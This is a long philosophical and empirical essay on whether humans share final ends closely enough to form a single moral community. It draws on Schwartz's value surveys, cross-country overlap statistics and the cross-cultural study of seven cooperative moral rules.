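# Human value diversity, convergence on final ends, and whether people form a single moral community

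## Final ends, moral community and the two assumptions

People differ in what they want, what they admire and what they think they owe one another. Psychologists and economists measure this diversity of values, and philosophers ask what it implies for ethics and for metaethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. In everyday moral arguments, people mostly treat the diversity as shallow. They assume that their opponents already share the values they appeal to, or that their opponents would agree with them after learning the facts. Either assumption could be true while the other is false.

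In a television interview in January 2025, US Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, invoked the Catholic idea of *ordo amoris*, the order of love. He said a person loves family first, then neighbours, then community, then fellow citizens, and only afterwards can "focus and prioritize the rest of the world". Pope Francis replied in a letter to the American bishops. According to Catholic News Service's *Pope to U.S.: Migration policies built on force, not truth*, the pope denied that Christian love is "a concentric expansion of interests" and pointed to the parable of the Good Samaritan, who helps a stranger.

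Part of the quarrel is about facts, and evidence could narrow it. President Trump's executive order on deportation described many unlawful migrants as serious threats to public safety, while the pope wrote that many had fled extreme poverty, persecution or insecurity. Another part is about the meaning of a doctrine both men accept, and people who know the tradition could argue it out. But even if the two agreed on every fact about migration and on what the doctrine originally meant, they might still disagree about how much weight to give a stranger's hardship compared with a cousin's. More facts about migrants would then be of no obvious use.

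The general public divides over the same question. *Moral Universalism* (Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden 2022), which reports a survey of 60 countries, found large variation both within and between countries in universalism, which means giving strangers the same weight as members of one's own group. Respondents divided a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people, such as a friend and a stranger from the same country, or a compatriot and a foreigner (*Universalism*, the published version). They could keep none of it, so plain selfishness does not explain the splits. *Moral Universalism* attributes the variation almost entirely to differing moral views about how to treat different relationships. But a moral view can rest on a factual belief. Someone might favour the friend because she thinks everybody ends up better off when friends look after each other, and evidence that this is false could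 change her mind.

### Wanting, valuing and judging

According to the most widely held theory, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Nora desires tea if she is disposed to do whatever she thinks will get her some, such as putting the kettle on or going to the shop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) also describes rival theories, which tie desire to pleasure, to attention or to things seeming good. The distinction between ends and means does not depend on which theory is right.

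A final end is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental desire is one she has because she believes its object will lead to something else she wants. A person can want the same thing in both ways. A father may want his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. Instrumental desires depend on beliefs, so if someone wants a petition only because she thinks it will make her street quiet, she has no reason left to want it once she learns that petitions achieve nothing. There is also an in-between case, in which a person wants something because it is an instance of her end rather than a means to it, as when someone who wants to be civil holds her tongue with a drunken reveller.

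One way to find a final end is to keep asking why something is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives the example of helping people in need. Helping them is good because it is good that their needs be met, and that may be good because it pleases them. At some point the only answer left is that something just is good, which means it is good in its own right.

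"Value" is a looser term than "final end". In the psychological sense, a person's values are whatever they treat as good or important, as an end or as a means. In another sense, a thing has value if it really is good, whatever anyone thinks of it. Diversity of values is diversity in the psychological sense, so two people can have different values but the same final ends.

Ends also differ in strength. Roughly, one desire is stronger than another if the person would act on it when she cannot satisfy both. So two people can have the same final ends and still clash because they rank them differently. That is probably the best reading of the dispute over the order of love, since Vance included the rest of the world on his list and the pope accepted that nations may protect their communities from violent criminals.

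A moral judgement is a verdict that something is right, wrong, owed or forbidden. Cognitivists think such verdicts are beliefs, which can be true or false. Non-cognitivists think they are attitudes closer to desire, so if Jane calls meat-eating wrong and Eric does not, their attitudes clash but neither need have a false belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that both camps can accept that moral disagreements typically come with clashing desires and often grow out of conflicting beliefs about non-moral facts. One can therefore ask where a dispute comes from without first deciding what moral judgements are. People disagree in belief when they hold different views of the facts, and in attitude when they want or approve of different things.

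### Three meanings of "moral community"

The phrase "moral community" has at least three uses, and only one of them has much to do with shared ends.

In the broadest sense, the moral community includes every being that is owed moral concern. *Social Constraints on Moral Address* (Carbonell 2019) uses a similarly broad notion, covering all who affect or are affected by one another morally. A community this broad could include infants and animals, who need not share anyone's standards.

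A narrower use of "moral community" covers only those whom others can hold to account. It comes from the philosopher P. F. Strawson's account of the "reactive attitudes", such as resentment, indignation and gratitude. *Conceptualizing moral health for military moral injury care* accordingly defines the moral community as the persons who are appropriate objects of these attitudes. To blame someone is to demand something of them, which makes sense only if they can understand the demand, so an infant belongs to the first community but not to this one. Carbonell adds that membership can be one-sided, because some marginalised people are readily blamed but cannot get their own complaints taken seriously. One example is a Hmong refugee family dealing with the American health care system. Power and standing explain this problem better than any difference in final ends.

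In the third sense, the one in question here, a moral community is a set of people who can settle their moral claims on one another by standards they all share. The bioethicist H. Tristram Engelhardt Jr. called people who cannot do this "moral strangers". Tao Lai Po-Wah (2018), in *H. Tristram Engelhardt Junior*, explains that moral strangers lack the common premises or common authorities they would need to resolve a moral controversy by sound argument, whereas "moral friends" have them. Moral strangers may still owe each other concern, and may still blame each other.

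Writers disagree about how large such a community can be. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's discussion of communitarianism, Alasdair MacIntyre defended the ideal of an intimate local community whose members share ends. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook shaped modern medical ethics, hold that a common morality applies to all persons in all places. *How “moral” are the principles of biomedical ethics?* reports this view and quotes their claim that some norms are "so widely shared that they form a stable social compact".

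### Uniformity and convergence

The uniformity assumption is the claim that people's present final ends are alike enough for them to form a single moral community. Some of its defenders appeal to the psychological unity of humankind, the idea that all people have the same basic mental design. The convergence assumption is the claim that people's final ends would become alike if they had full information and reasoned faultlessly. The desires a person would have under those conditions are called idealised desires. Michael Smith made a strong claim of this kind in *The Moral Problem* (1994), that the desires of all fully rational agents would converge.

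Each assumption can hold without the other, as the question of strangers and family shows.

| | Idealised ends would be alike | Idealised ends would differ |
|---|---|---|
| **Present ends are alike** | Everyone already gives strangers the same weight, and quarrels are over what helps them. Full information leaves the ends as they are. | Everyone gives strangers the same weight out of trust in one religious authority. Without that trust, some would favour their kin and others would not. |
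| **Present ends differ** | Some favour their kin only because they have never pictured a stranger's life. With full information, all would settle on one weighting. | Some favour their kin and others do not, and no fact or argument would change either group. |

The top right cell is easy to overlook. In *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Sobel (1999) observes that an overwhelming amount of the moral argument that produced agreement in the past relied on religious belief and authority. Agreement also came from a moral vocabulary and education that the parties already shared, and from audiences being in no position to object. Sobel is arguing against using past agreement as evidence for Smith's claim. But the observation is also a reason not to treat present agreement as a sign of what people would want after reflection, since agreement with such causes might not last once those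 causes are gone.

The two mixed cells can occur only if information sometimes changes people's final ends. Otherwise idealised ends would be the same as present ends, and the two assumptions would be either both true or both false. A tradition going back at least to David Hume denies that beliefs can dictate what a person should want for its own sake. Even if that is right, experience may still change final ends by routes other than reasoning. The entry on desire describes one theory on which a small child, dry and fed whenever its mother is near, comes to want her presence for its own sake. So the mixed cells are possible, but anyone who relies on convergence needs to explain how getting the facts right would change an end and not just the choice of means.

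The term "convergence assumption" is also used for a claim about moral beliefs. In *An Alternative to Relativism*, Davis uses it for the claim that everyone would converge on the moral truth under ideal conditions. Davis calls a disagreement "deep" if it would persist among fully informed people who make no mistakes of reasoning. Davis argues, against many philosophers, that deep disagreement would not force a choice between relativism and giving up on moral truth, because one could still hold that at least one of the two parties is wrong. If Davis is right, a failure to converge would not settle whether there is moral truth. It would still count against a single moral community, because the two parties would have no further evidence to settle which of them was wrong.

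### From alike ends to one community

People who rely on either assumption seldom spell out the rest of the argument. A reasonable reconstruction is this:

1. People form a single moral community if they can settle their moral claims on one another by standards they all share.
2. If people's final ends are alike, any moral dispute among them is a disagreement in belief.
3. Evidence and sound reasoning can settle disagreements in belief, and everyone accepts them as standards.
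4. People's present final ends are alike (the uniformity assumption).
5. People's final ends would become alike if they corrected their beliefs and reasoning (the convergence assumption).
6. The standards people would share after such correction can settle the claims they make on one another now.
7. Therefore people form a single moral community.

Premises 1 to 3 support the conclusion if premise 4 is true or if premises 5 and 6 are both true, so the argument needs only one of the two assumptions. Relying on convergence also requires premise 6, which is a substantial claim. Nobody has full information, and each party to a dispute can say that a better-informed opponent would agree with them. An agreement that people would reach under conditions they will never be in may do little for them now.

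But refuting premises 4 and 5 would not refute the conclusion. Engelhardt's moral friends can resolve a controversy by appealing to an authority they all acknowledge, and people with quite different ends might in principle accept the same judge or procedure.

Premise 2 has a more immediate problem. Whether it is true depends on what "alike" means.

### Kinds of agreement

Sobel gives the example of two people sharing a cake. If both want the first person to have the larger slice, they want the same state of the world, and their desires don't conflict. If each wants the larger slice for himself, only one can get what he wants, even though their desires have the same self-directed content, meaning that each wants the same thing for himself. If everyone desired only their own pleasure, their desires would all be the same in this second sense. On Sobel's reading, Smith's convergence claim is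 about self-directed content.

So premise 2 is false if "alike" means alike in self-directed content. The two people who each want the cake for themselves can agree on every fact about it and still be in conflict.

The same holds for family. Every parent could follow the rule "Put your own children first", and their ends would then have identical self-directed content, but they would still compete for the same school places. Someone who wants every child to do well wants a state of the world, and others can want that same state. A survey that finds parents everywhere devoted to their own children shows a real similarity between them, but it doesn't show that anyone cares about other people's children.

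A weaker kind of agreement may help here. Everyone, including the parents who lose out, might accept that each parent has good reason to favour her own child. Sobel calls this convergence about each agent's reasons, and notes that it is possible however much people differ in what they want. It could give rivals a common standard for judging one another's conduct, though it would not determine who gets the place.

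Agreement can also be more or less specific. Two people might both want to hear the Rolling Stones album *Exile on Main Street* very loud, or they might both want to listen to music. Sobel calls the first agreement thicker and the second thinner. Very thin agreement can nearly always be found, because perhaps every rational agent wants to live a good life or to avoid mistakes. A defender of convergence can answer any apparent disagreement by describing the two ends more generally until they match, so no evidence could count against a claim of agreement that does not fix a level of generality.

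Beauchamp and Childress acknowledge this feature of their own four principles, which are autonomy, beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice. *Religion Welcome Here* quotes them describing these as "broad, abstract, and content-thin", unlike the concrete, content-rich norms of particular moralities. Some parts of the common morality have more content, such as the rules against lying and stealing. But Vance and Francis could both accept beneficence, just as they both accept that love has an order, without getting any closer to agreeing about migrants.

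The argument above requires people to agree on ends closely enough that, if they also agreed about the facts, they would reach the same verdict on the case in front of them. For strangers and family, the shared end must therefore include how much weight each gets, since "help people" doesn't determine how much of the $1,000 goes to the friend.

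## How similar human values are, and how similarity is measured

Most research on how similar people's values are is about far more general questions than how to divide $1,000. Much of it relies on the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who sorts values into ten types and asks people how much each one matters to them. His surveys are the main evidence that people everywhere have much the same priorities. They are good evidence about national averages, but the uniformity assumption is about individual people and their final ends, and the surveys support it much less than the headline figures suggest.

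### Ten basic values

Schwartz defines a value as a desirable goal that applies across many situations and serves as a guiding principle in someone's life. He derived his ten types from biological needs, social coordination and the survival of groups, which he considered universal requirements of human existence. To check that the list was complete, he invited researchers in other countries to add missing values. Researchers in 18 countries did so, and *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) reports that none of the additions called for an eleventh type. The table lists the ten types in order of importance, with their average ratings in samples from 13 nations.

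| Value | What someone who holds it wants | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people they see often | 4.72 |
| Self-direction | To think, choose and create for themselves | 4.42 |
| Universalism | Tolerance, and the welfare of all people and of nature | 4.42 |
| Security | Safety and stability for themselves and their society | 4.38 |
| Conformity | Not to upset others or break social expectations | 4.19 |
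| Achievement | Success by their society's standards | 3.85 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure | 3.73 |
| Stimulation | Excitement and novelty | 3.08 |
| Tradition | To respect the customs of their culture or religion | 2.85 |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | 2.35 |

Schwartz's universalism is broader than what Cappelen and colleagues measured. It includes wisdom, world peace and protecting the environment, and a person can rate all of these highly without giving a stranger's interests the same weight as a cousin's.

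The theory also describes how the values relate to one another. People who value power highly tend to value universalism less, and the same is true of self-direction and conformity. Schwartz found nearly the same pattern of oppositions everywhere he studied. This suggests that people face similar trade-offs between values, though they can still disagree about which value to put first.

In the original questionnaire, the Schwartz Value Survey, respondents rate 56 or 57 items such as "social justice" or "wealth", each with a short explanation. The scale runs from −1 (opposed to my principles) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance), and the score for each type of value is the average of its items. Many people find it hard to rate abstract words this way, so Schwartz devised a second instrument, the Portrait Values Questionnaire. Respondents read short descriptions of people,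 such as someone to whom it is important to be rich, and report how much each person is like them. The European Social Survey uses 21 of these descriptions and the World Values Survey uses ten, one for each type of value.

Some respondents give high marks to everything. To correct for this, GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting each person's average from their ratings. Schwartz and Bardi make a similar correction for each national sample. Centring is sensible, but it leaves only relative priorities. A person who cares intensely about all ten values will have the same centred profile as one who cares mildly about all ten.

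### The common ranking

Schwartz and Bardi compared how three sets of samples ranked values: roughly representative samples of adults in 13 nations or regions within them, schoolteachers in 56 nations, and college students in 54. All three ranked benevolence first and power last, with self-direction and universalism second and third or tied for those places. The rankings differed mostly in the middle. For instance, students ranked achievement fourth, while the other two groups ranked it sixth.

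An average can hide disagreement between nations, so Schwartz and Bardi also correlated each nation's ten ratings with the average ratings of all the other nations. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together exactly. The mean correlation was .92 for the 13 nations, .90 for teachers and .91 for students. The ranking seems to form early. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports the hierarchy typical of adults among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand.

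The exceptions include all the black African samples of teachers and students, which rated conformity above everything else and self-direction unusually low. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same. The correlation for Ugandan students was only .57. Schwartz and Bardi suggest that growing up in large, hierarchical households, with more than ten people on average, makes conformity more important and independence more disruptive. Some of the gap may come from bad data, since respondents in a few of these samples did not clearly distinguish several of the ten values. But African samples without this problem also rated conformity highest.

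A correlation of .9 also leaves room for considerable disagreement. Most samples put power, tradition and stimulation near the bottom, and this alone produces a high correlation. Reversing only the top five ratings in the table, so that conformity comes first and benevolence fifth, gives a profile that still correlates .95 with the original.

Schwartz and Bardi stress that groups can share the general ranking of values and still differ substantially. In their data, the values of American students and Singaporean teachers each have a correlation of .89 with those of their counterparts worldwide. Yet the Americans ranked universalism seventh, behind achievement and hedonism, while the Singaporeans ranked security first and put conformity above self-direction. Schwartz and Bardi describe both samples as distinctive compared with the worldwide average.

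A more basic limitation is that each national profile is an average over people and may not match that of anyone in the nation. If half a country put tradition first and power last, and the other half did the opposite, both values would come out in the middle. To learn about individuals, one has to look at how ratings vary within countries as well as between them.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

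Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, used three datasets, each with a different measure. The datasets contained responses to the Schwartz Value Survey from 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, to the Portrait Values Questionnaire from 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, and to the World Values Survey from 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries.

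The between-country share of a value is the part of its total variation that lies between countries' averages, with the rest being variation among people in the same country. According to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), this share was only 2 to 12 per cent on average. Fischer and Schwartz conclude that there is more consensus than disagreement across countries, and that strong claims that culture determines values are false. Conformity was the only value whose pattern suggested that it might be part of a culture shared by people in the same country.

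Fischer and Schwartz tested whether their results arose because people rate themselves relative to those around them, and ruled this out. Such ratings would hide national differences, since a Swede who is traditional by Swedish standards might give the same answer as a Nigerian who is traditional by Nigerian ones.

So a person's nationality is a poor guide to their values, which counts against the view that nations have values alien to one another. But the between-country share of variation in values can be small either because people everywhere agree or because every country contains the same disagreements.

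If *b* is the variance (the usual squared measure of spread) between country averages and *w* is the variance among compatriots, the expected squared difference is 2*w* between two random compatriots and 2*w* + 2*b* between two people from different countries. If a tenth of the total variance lies between countries, the figure for compatriots is only 10 per cent lower than the figure for people from different countries. After taking square roots to undo the squaring, compatriots are about 5 per cent closer.

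Another way to measure similarity is to compare one person's rating of a value with the ratings of a compatriot and a foreigner. If values follow a bell curve, the foreigner's rating will be the closer one about 48 per cent of the time, so the compatriot is only slightly more likely to be the better match. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much compatriots differ from each other.

National averages can be quite far apart. The World Values Survey includes questions about trust in science, answered on a ten-point scale. Relative to the spread of answers, no two countries differed more than India and Libya, which averaged 6.1 and 8.9. But answers within India varied so much that two randomly chosen Indians would differ by about 2.4 points on average, nearly as much as the two national averages did. Trust in science is closer to a belief than to a final end, but the same can happen with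 any trait.

Fischer and Schwartz also report that people almost everywhere largely agree that values to do with autonomy, relatedness and competence are important. This agreement among individuals supports the uniformity assumption more directly than the small between-country share does.

### The overlap coefficient

Another way to express similarity is to draw two groups' answers as curves and measure how much of the area they share. If both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the overlap depends only on *d*, the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The curves cross halfway between the averages, and the shared area consists of one tail from each curve, cut off at a distance of *d*/2 from that curve's own average. So

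overlap = 2Φ(−|*d*|/2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. For *d* = 0.5, Φ(−0.25) is about 0.40, and doubling it gives 80 per cent.

Overlap figures sound high, but they are easier to interpret as how often you could correctly guess, from one person's answer, which of two equally large groups they belong to. That rate ranges from half the time with 100 per cent overlap to always with no overlap.

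| Difference (*d*) | Overlap | Correct guesses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 54% | A "small" effect by psychologists' convention |
| 0.39 | 84.5% | 58% | The average pair of countries |
| 0.5 | 80% | 60% | Americans and Yemenis on trust in science |
| 0.8 | 69% | 66% | A "large" effect by the same convention |
| 1.6 | 42% | 79% | Indians and Libyans on trust in science |
| about 3.8 | 6% | 97% | Pakistan and the most permissive countries on sexual morality |

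The country examples come from *A New Way to Look at the Data* (2018), in which Hanel, Maio and Manstead argue for reporting overlap. They used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. Their 22 variables were Schwartz's ten values and twelve others, including several kinds of trust, left-right politics, and attitudes to dishonesty, domestic violence and sexual behaviour. They compared all 1,770 pairs of countries, and did the same for groups defined by religion, education, income, age and gender.

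Average overlap was 84 per cent between countries and about 91 per cent between religious denominations. It was 96 per cent between education, income and age groups, and 97 per cent between men and women. By this measure, countries differ from one another more than the other groups do, though the differences are still small.

Some of the gaps behind these averages are very large. On sexual morality, which included abortion and homosexuality, the lowest overlap was 6 per cent. The median answer was 1.1 in Pakistan and 7.1 in the Netherlands and Sweden, on a scale where 10 means always justifiable. On domestic violence, the overlap between Rwanda and Sweden was 28 per cent, although the average Rwandan still rated such violence closer to unjustifiable than to justifiable.

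Some of the averages are high partly because of how Hanel and colleagues set up the comparisons. Nine levels of education make 36 pairs, and many of those pairs are close together, such as people who finished secondary school and people who nearly did. Overlap on sexual morality between the least and the most educated was 74 per cent.

The 84 per cent overlap also expresses roughly the same fact as Fischer and Schwartz's result in different units, so it doesn't independently confirm their finding. If country averages follow a bell curve, a between-country share of 10 per cent implies an average *d* of about 0.38, and hence an overlap of about 85 per cent. Someone could make nations seem similar by quoting the 84 per cent, or different by quoting a *d* of 0.39, which lies between the conventional "small" and "medium".

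Hanel and colleagues have a decent reason for preferring overlap as a measure. In their experiments, people judged the size of a difference more accurately from overlapping curves than from bar charts with a shortened axis, which made small gaps look huge. The high overlap figures do correct a common exaggeration of how different foreigners are.

### Why high overlap is not agreement

Overlap compares groups, so a higher overlap does not always mean less disagreement between individuals, who are the members of a moral community. Suppose that in each of two countries, half the people think abortion is justified and half think it is not. The overlap is 100 per cent, yet two people chosen at random, whether from the same country or not, have an even chance of disagreeing. If instead 90 per cent think it is justified in one country and 70 per cent in the other, the overlap drops to 80 per cent,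 but a person from the first country and a person from the second have only a 34 per cent chance of disagreeing.

Because overlap alone is not enough, Hanel and colleagues add a second measure, the absolute effect, which is the difference between two groups' medians as a percentage of the scale. It is useful when two groups barely overlap but are on the same side of an issue. Indians and Libyans overlap by 42 per cent on trust in science, but most people in both countries trust it. Hanel and colleagues count two groups as more different than similar only if overlap is below 50 per cent and the absolute effect is above 50 per cent. Only 274 of 41,821 comparisons met both conditions, all of them between countries. But if two countries are each evenly split on an issue, their medians are the same, so the absolute effect, like overlap, cannot detect the disagreement within them.

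Comparing countries on one trait at a time is also a problem because a person's outlook consists of many traits. If two countries differ by *d* on each of *k* unrelated traits, their distance across all the traits is *d* times the square root of *k*. With *d* = 0.39 and 22 traits, the distance is about 1.83 standard deviations, and the overlap falls from 84.5 per cent on one trait to about 36 per cent on all 22. Someone who saw a person's answers on all 22 traits could tell which of the two countries the person came from 82 per cent of the time.

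That calculation assumes the traits are independent, but real traits are correlated. People who think homosexuality is unjustifiable often think the same of abortion, so the second answer adds little to the first. If every pair of traits had a correlation of 0.2 and every gap ran in the same direction, overall overlap would be about 69 per cent. If the gaps ran against the correlations, it could be lower than 36 per cent. The true figure for a typical pair of countries depends on which traits correlate and how.

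The overlap across many traits is the right figure for judging whether people from another country have a recognisably different outlook overall. But a moral dispute is usually about one or two traits, so an average over 22 isn't relevant to it. For example, if Pakistan and the Netherlands have similar views on the value of adventure, that doesn't help a Pakistani and a Dutch person settle an argument about homosexuality.

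### Where countries differ most

Abstract values are among the things on which countries differ least. Saucier, Kenner and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural differences in a global "survey of world views"*, surveyed 8,883 people, nearly all students, in 33 countries with about two thirds of the world's population, using questions from measures of nearly 50 psychological variables. Countries differed most in religion, everyday norms of behaviour, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnic nationalism. They differed less in values, although cross-cultural psychologists study values far more often.

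*Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) found a similar pattern among the general public, using 243 questions from the World Values Survey. Differences between countries accounted for an average of 31 per cent of the variation in answers about sexuality, 26 per cent for religion and only 9 per cent for science and technology. The importance of family varied very little between countries. No question showed more variation between countries than within them. Even for sexuality, the three-person comparison above would favour the foreigner about 44 per cent of the time.

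These results fit Sobel's distinction between thick and thin agreement. People can easily agree that family is important but have a harder time agreeing on who should obey whom in a family, or whether two men can start one. Agreement is usually highest in the surveys with the most general questions, as would be expected whether or not people's ends are alike.

### The same value, different acts

If people give the same rating to a word but have different things in mind, their ratings make their values look more similar than they are. Hanel and colleagues studied what they call value instantiation by asking 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, and about 35 people in each country responded to each one.

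Some answers differed strikingly between countries. When the value was protecting the environment, 62 per cent of the Brazilians mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indians. When it was creativity, 57 per cent of the British respondents mentioned art, compared with 6 per cent of the Indians. Brazilians associated family security with electric fences, and Indians mentioned caste when they wrote about equality.

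But such large differences were rare, and the researchers had expected more. Responses varied so much within each country that few national patterns emerged. The Indian answers were also hard to interpret, perhaps because many respondents were not fluent enough in English for open-ended questions. In a second study, 677 Brazilian and British students tried to match 138 examples to the values they illustrated and mostly succeeded, including with examples from the other country. Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries hold similar values and instantiate them similarly.

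There were exceptions here too. Most of the British students took "living your own life and not following the crowd" as an example of freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians took it as an example of self-discipline, which conflicts with freedom in Schwartz's theory.

People can share an end and still pursue it differently because their circumstances differ. A family in a dangerous city puts up an electric fence and a family in a quiet one doesn't, but both want to be safe. If they swapped houses, they would presumably swap views about fences.

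Equality is a harder case. Hanel and colleagues cite earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as other Europeans did but supported gender equality less. In Turkey, people who rated equality higher were slightly less likely to support gender equality, whereas in most other European countries they were more likely to. The difference seems to be about whom equality covers, or in which respects. The ratings fit two explanations equally well. The difference may rest on beliefs about men and women that evidence could correct, or some people may want equality among citizens but not between husbands and wives.

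### What the ratings can show about final ends

The surveys found no sign that large parts of humanity put power over others at the top and the welfare of their friends at the bottom. The ratings would probably have revealed such a pattern, which would have seriously undermined the uniformity assumption. The ratings also correlate with behavior. Schwartz and Bardi cite studies from many countries that link them to voting, choice of occupation, cooperation and delinquency. In Finland and Israel, people who tend to present themselves in a good light did not give systematically different ratings.

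Still, a guiding principle need not be a final end. Two people can rate national security at 7, one because she loves her country for its own sake and the other because he wants to stay alive. If emigrating became the safer option, only she would still care about the nation. The wealth item has the same ambiguity. When the Brazilians in the instantiation study gave examples of wealth, they often described a good family life, which suggests that money mattered to them mainly as a means to that life or a part of it.

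Measured similarity also depends on which items are counted. Schwartz and Bardi left eleven items out of their scores because their meanings varied across cultures. This is good practice, since ratings of a word can't be usefully compared if people understand it differently. But the eleven include true friendship, mature love, a spiritual life and meaning in life, which are among the things people are most likely to want for their own sake. The common ranking therefore covers only values that people understand in roughly the same way.

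Many of the values are also defined relative to the person who holds them. Benevolence, which ranks first in most countries, is concern for the people one sees often, and achievement is one's own success. More similarity in these values can mean more conflict between people, as with the parents competing for school places.

Finally, respondents rate each value separately and never have to choose between them, so someone can call both loyalty and equality supremely important. In the 13 national samples, benevolence averaged 4.72 and Schwartz's universalism 4.42, which suggests that people care somewhat more about those close to them than about humanity at large. But the averages don't show how a respondent would divide $1,000 between a friend and a stranger, and even two people with identical ratings could divide it quite differently.

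## Where moral judgements agree and where they differ

People's ratings of abstract values do not show how they would judge a particular theft, affair or gift. Researchers have found that people across the world agree almost unanimously on some of these matters and are almost completely opposed on others. Neither finding is direct evidence about final ends, since people can reach the same verdict from different ends, or opposite verdicts from the same ends.

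Suppose two towns disagree about whether adults must take in their elderly parents. They may have different final ends, or rank the same ends differently, or apply the same ranking differently because only one town has decent nursing homes. Better information about nursing homes would settle the dispute only in the last case.

### Seven rules that no society rejected

*Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) argues that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, repaying favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting other people's property.

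They tested this on a standard sample of 60 societies from the Human Relations Area Files, a large archive of ethnographies. The societies came from six regions, and each had at least 1,200 pages of material and at least one ethnographer who had lived there for more than a year. From 603 sources they collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms. Two of the researchers read every paragraph and noted whether it showed people judging any of the seven behaviours good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant. The readers agreed only moderately at first, then discussed their differences until they agreed on every code.

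Of the 962 moral judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who could admire open theft because it showed that the thief feared no one. In seven other paragraphs, the Chuuk approved of respecting property.

Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral universals*, used a computer to extend the search to 256 societies. They listed words for each rule, such as "clan" for family and "gallant" for heroism, and counted them in 9,653 paragraphs. They then used the earlier hand-coding to estimate which word counts indicate that a paragraph expresses a given rule.

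| Rule | 60 societies, coded by hand | Same 60, by word count | All 256, by word count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help your family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Help your group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocate | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Be brave (word count: or generous) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Divide disputed goods fairly | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

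Ethnographers recorded moral opinions haphazardly, and the more paragraphs the archive held on a society, the more of the seven rules turned up. A gap in the hand-coded column is therefore not evidence that a society lacks that rule.

The word counts add less evidence than the number of societies suggests. The method classified about 80 per cent of paragraphs correctly, but few paragraphs express any given rule, so false positives far outnumbered correct detections. For family, human readers found 138 paragraphs, while the method flagged 579, of which only 110 were correct. Word counts also cannot distinguish a paragraph that praises helping one's family from one that condemns it, as Alfano and colleagues acknowledge. The claim that nobody judges these behaviours bad therefore still depends on the evidence from the 60 societies.

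The hand-coding was also biased, because readers were instructed to count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, so an ethnographer's choice of words could produce a positive result. Still, dozens of ethnographers are unlikely to have lived among people who despised helping their kin without mentioning it. The result is good evidence against the view that moral codes vary without limit.

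### What the seven rules leave open

They leave open who benefits from them. The coding instructions describe respect for property as not stealing "from your group at least", so a society that admires raids on its neighbours still meets the description. Alfano and colleagues quote an account of Bedouin life in which stealing an enemy's cattle is "an exploit to be proud of", and another in which Pashtun parents encourage children to steal from other houses. A slaveholder and an abolitionist can also both say that one should respect property. Curry and colleagues note that societies differed in who could own what, and that some allowed people to own other people.

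People also seem to condemn wrongs less when they are remote. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (Fessler, Barrett and colleagues, 2015) found that people judged acts less harshly if they happened far away or long ago, or if local authorities approved of them.

The larger gap concerns priorities. Curry and colleagues recorded only whether a rule was present, and they say they could not measure how strongly people held it or what they did when rules conflicted. They had the impression that societies ranked the rules differently, with some putting family before the group and others the group before family, and some demanding revenge where others preferred to keep the peace. Seven rules can be ranked in 5,040 orders, and the finding that nobody judges any of the rules bad is compatible with every one of those orders.

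In a comment published with the study, the philosopher David Wong gives an example from Confucianism. Confucius said that a son should not report his father to the authorities for stealing a sheep, while Xunzi, a later Confucian, held that a son should follow righteousness rather than his father. Presumably both honoured fathers and disapproved of theft, and no further fact about the case would have resolved their disagreement. They ranked these values differently, and people could do so even if they agreed on all seven rules.

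A few of the examples look more like a difference in ends. Alfano and colleagues quote an ethnographer's report that the !Kung of southern Africa do not value fighting, have no ideal of brave masculinity, and regard healers as their heroes. Alfano and colleagues suggest that such cases reflect competition between the rules rather than a rejection of bravery. That may be right, but it is hard to see what evidence would count against it, because the theory already allows people to condemn a cooperative act when it interferes with a larger form of cooperation.

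The studies also treat each society as having one morality. The psychologist Paul Bloom, another commentator, mentions utilitarian friends who deny that kinship has special moral weight, and anarchists who reject deference. Curry and colleagues reply that such people are outliers. This is a fair defence of a theory about societies, but it does little to support the uniformity assumption, because outliers also have final ends.

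### Fairness, equal or proportional

Fairness has the weakest evidence of the seven rules. The readers found it in only nine of the 60 societies. They also disagreed about it more than about anything else, because the third reader counted sharing in general, while the other two counted only divisions that settled a dispute.

People who all want a fair division may still disagree about which division is fair. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also commenting on the study, describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who had done more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the one who had done less thought an equal split was fairer. Each preferred the rule that paid them more, so their apparent disagreement over principle may partly reflect self-interest.

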